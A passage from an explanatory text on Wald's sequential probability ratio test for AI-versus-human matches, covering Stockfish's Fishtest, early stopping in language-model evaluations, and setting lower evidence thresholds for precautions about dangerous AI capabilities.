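Play stops when the total reaches +2.94, where the organizers accept the 60% hypothesis, or −2.94, where they accept the 50% hypothesis. These limits are the natural logarithms of 19 and 1/19, so the match ends when the result is 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

The upper limit of 19 keeps the error near 5% no matter how often anyone checks the score. Every sequence of games that ends at that limit is at least 19 times as likely for a 60% player as for a 50% player. A 60% player reaches the limit about 95% of the time, so a 50% player can reach it at most about 95/19 = 5% of the time.

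For the average length, suppose the AI really is the 60% player. Its total rises by 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020 per game on average. It finishes at +2.94 in 95% of matches and −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. The match therefore takes about

2.65/0.020 ≈ 130 games

If the AI is the 50% player, the average is also about 130. A match of fixed length with the same two error rates takes

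((1.645 × 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.49)/0.1)² ≈ 265 games

(The earlier figure of 194 games allowed a 20% chance of missing the stronger player.) So the sequential test takes about half as many games on average. It can end after as few as 14 straight losses or 17 straight wins, so AlphaGo Master's 60-game winning run would have ended it at game 17. The Generals.io program's 32–18 score against shimatetsu gives a total of only +1.8, so its developers would have needed more games.

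The test saves fewer games when the AI's true win rate is between the two hypothesized rates. If the AI wins 55% of its games, the match takes about 213 games on average, some matches run much longer, and the two verdicts are about equally likely. Organizers can set a maximum number of games, but they should call a match that reaches it inconclusive. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. After 17 straight wins the observed rate is 100%, but the result only supports a win rate of 60% over one of 50%. These calculations, like the earlier ones, assume that the games are independent.

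### How chess-engine developers use it

The developers of the chess program Stockfish test nearly every change to its code with a version of Wald's test, described in the project's *Fishtest Mathematics*. The new version plays the old one, and the system scores the games in pairs, which takes far fewer games than scoring them one by one. The hypotheses are tiny differences in strength, measured on a version of the Elo scale that makes the length of the test independent of how many games are drawn.

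Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a standard change to pass two tests. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first test, and six times as long in the second. In the logs, the first test compares a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2, and the second compares 0.5 with 2.5, both with limits of ±2.94. One change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) passed the tests after 89,472 and 95,880 games. In the second test it won 24,537 games, lost 24,098 and drew the rest, scoring 50.2%, a lead of about 1.6 Elo points.

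A useless change has about a 5% chance of passing the first test and a smaller chance of passing the second, so fewer than one in 400 pass both. That protection matters when developers try many ideas. The rules also require developers to test each idea separately. They can combine at most two failed changes for another attempt, and only if both are trivial.

The record also includes failures. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) reports a change that passed its first test after 134,144 games but failed its second after 75,360. It still went into a development build, apparently because it raised the number of test positions in which the engine found a forced checkmate from 3,337 to 3,437. Another change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), passed two tests in very long games but scored about 1.5 points worse than the old version in short ones. In both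 cases, whether the new version is better depends on the conditions and on what the developers want.

No person will play 90,000 games, but tests of language models can use the same method. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) check the results after each batch of questions and require stronger evidence at every check than a single test would need. For ten checks and an overall error rate of 5%, a difference has to reach about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. Among 206 models that answer questions about images, stopping once the margin of error fell to 2.5 points avoided 80% of the testing. The savings are much smaller when two models are close, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that separating them may take almost the whole test.

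*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that lets organizers stop a match of planned length early. At each point, they calculate the chance that the full match would end in a significant result if the players were equal from then on, and they stop if that chance is high enough. Suppose the AI needs 61 wins in 100 games, which an equal player would get 1.8% of the time. If the AI has 41 wins after 60 games, it needs at least 20 more from the last 40, which an equal player would get 56% of the time. A rule of stopping at 50% would end the match there. At least half of the equal players who reach the 50% threshold would go on to get 61 wins, so at most 2 × 1.8 = 3.6% of equal players can reach it.

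### When a lower bar is right

At four hours a game, even 130 games would take a Go professional 65 eight-hour days. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that developers release new models every few weeks or months, while academic papers take about a year. A strict test can therefore give a precise answer about a model that hardly anybody still uses. Luck-reducing scores and paired questions help, but people sometimes have to decide on weak evidence.

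How much evidence they need depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of acting on a false claim and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

F/(F + M)

A Go player choosing between two programs to practice with loses about the same whichever one she wrongly picks, so she should take the one that is ahead, even if she is barely more than 50% sure it is better. A company that plans to replace its forecasters with a bot may find that dismissing them wrongly would cost nine times as much as keeping them wrongly. It should be at least 90% sure that the bot is better, and a high finish in one tournament wouldn't justify that much confidence.

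Dangerous capabilities call for a lower threshold. Suppose missing a real danger would do 20 times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. Precautions are then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. Someone who gave odds of 10 to 1 that an AI was no better than experts at a dangerous task, and then saw evidence as strong as AlphaGo's 4–1 win, would put the probability that it was better at 21%. That is too low to announce that the AI outperforms experts, but easily high enough to justify precautions.

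For some dangers, the evidence in the first row of the table is enough. One success without help, in a test that others can verify, shows that an AI can complete a harmful task, whatever its average success rate. A test with no successes is much weaker evidence that it can't. An AI that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a small test, but somebody who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe therefore needs a large test and an upper limit on the success rate.

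Wald's test can reflect this difference in costs. Suppose the organizers accept a 20% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of missing a real 60% player. The limits become

upper: ln(0.99/0.20) = +1.60

lower: ln(0.01/0.80) = −4.38

Nine straight wins are now enough to raise the alarm, down from 17, but clearing the AI takes at least 20 straight losses, up from 14. On average, the test takes about 76 games if the AI has a 60% chance of winning each game and about 156 if it has a 50% chance.

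A lower bar produces more false alarms, and people may stop taking them seriously. If ten harmless models each take this test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. A lower bar works best for precautions that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release while a larger test runs. It applies only to the decision to take precautions. A developer who holds back a model after nine wins in a row can say that the model may be better than the experts, but still needs the evidence in the table before claiming that it is better.
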